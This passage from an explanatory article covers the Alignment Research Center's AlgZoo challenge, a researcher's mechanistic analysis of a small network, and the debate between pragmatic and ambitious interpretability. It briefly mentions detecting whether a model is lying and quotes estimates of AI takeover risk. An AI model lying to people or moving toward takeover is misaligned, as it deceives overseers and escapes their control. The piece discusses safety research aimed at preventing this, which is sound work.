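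The other reader, Keane, focused on position. He found that the hidden activations move along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and that the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. The network also has to distinguish a sequence in which the largest number comes before the second largest from one in which the same two numbers appear in reverse order. It uses an offset, about a quarter of the size of the main signal, that raises the score of one position and lowers the score of the other. Ablating almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the network needs the 11 neurons that ARC couldn't simplify.

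Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. Keane would need to use the weights to deduce the correlations he had so far only observed in runs. Hilton added that Keane seemed to be getting close.

Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large number arrives. This pattern is fairly stable, and it determines which ReLUs pass their input on and which block it, so the remaining steps of the network can be multiplied together into a single matrix. Each ordered pair of positions for the two largest numbers has its own matrix, which makes 90 for a sequence of ten. In the matrices where the largest number comes before the second largest, two or three directions account for nearly all the variation in the scores, while a single direction accounts for about 90% when it comes after.

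This is much closer to the weights than a description of a spiral, and 90 cases are far easier to handle than tens of thousands of regions. However, to make the network easier to read, Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, which raised its accuracy to 100%. The errors that bring it down to 95.3% must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which his simplification removes. His account may explain how the network gets the answer right in the simplified case, but an estimate of the network's accuracy also has to include the effect of the other numbers. Keane said he wasn't sure he had followed the brief.

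No solution to ARC's challenge seems to have appeared since. According to a contestant, jamesrahenry, methods based on sampling led the first phase of ARC's public contest, even though it used random networks.

### Small networks in full, or large ones in part

ARC released AlgZoo after a debate about what interpretability should aim for. In late 2025, advocates of "pragmatic" interpretability argued for partial understanding of large models, judged by its usefulness. The "ambitious" side holds that researchers should try to explain networks completely. ARC belongs to the ambitious side but thinks that side has neglected the obvious place to start, which is understanding slightly complex models in full. Researchers have put much more work into understanding small parts of enormously complex models.

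Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying doesn't need to derive its accuracy to three decimal places. The pragmatic case also draws on disappointing experience. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, when researchers tried to use a favoured family of interpretability methods for practical tasks such as detecting lies, it generally did no better than simpler methods. Many then gave up hope that any single technique would be enough, even actually understanding the model. Shlegeris had drawn a similar lesson from causal scrubbing.

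ARC replies that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding a language model requires understanding mechanisms like these. If explaining a few hundred parameters is still a serious research problem, explaining a few billion is out of reach. The argument is sound, but it applies only to people who want a full explanation, which the pragmatic side has given up on.

The 432-parameter network may also be harder to explain than its size suggests. ARC's own design uses 22 neurons, each with a clear purpose, while training had to fit a solution into 16. A larger network might have room for a tidier mechanism, in which case small networks would be a poor guide to how hard large ones are to explain. But nobody has shown that large networks are tidier, and their size creates other problems.

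The deeper disagreement is about whether partial understanding will be enough for safety. *Returning to ARC* argues that without knowing why a network works, nobody can tell which change in its inputs would stop it working. A lie detector that performs well in tests might fail in the situations that matter. ARC's executive director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He counts the less ambitious kinds of interpretability among those methods and describes ARC's work as a backup in case they fail. On this view, the two programmes prepare for different outcomes, and it makes sense for many researchers to work on the existing methods.

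He also says the ambitious aim depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he rates at less than 50-50. The 432-parameter network so far counts against the second assumption, since training found its weights automatically and people have spent far longer trying to explain them without success. But he hopes that a search like the one that trains networks could also find their explanations, and hand analysis doesn't test that. ARC calls its work on AlgZoo a warm-up for such search algorithms, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

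ARC's director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks this compares well with most other projects, and expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. These are one person's judgements about his own organisation, and a method that performed as well as sampling on the 432-parameter network and the five others trained in the same way would be better evidence than any of them.
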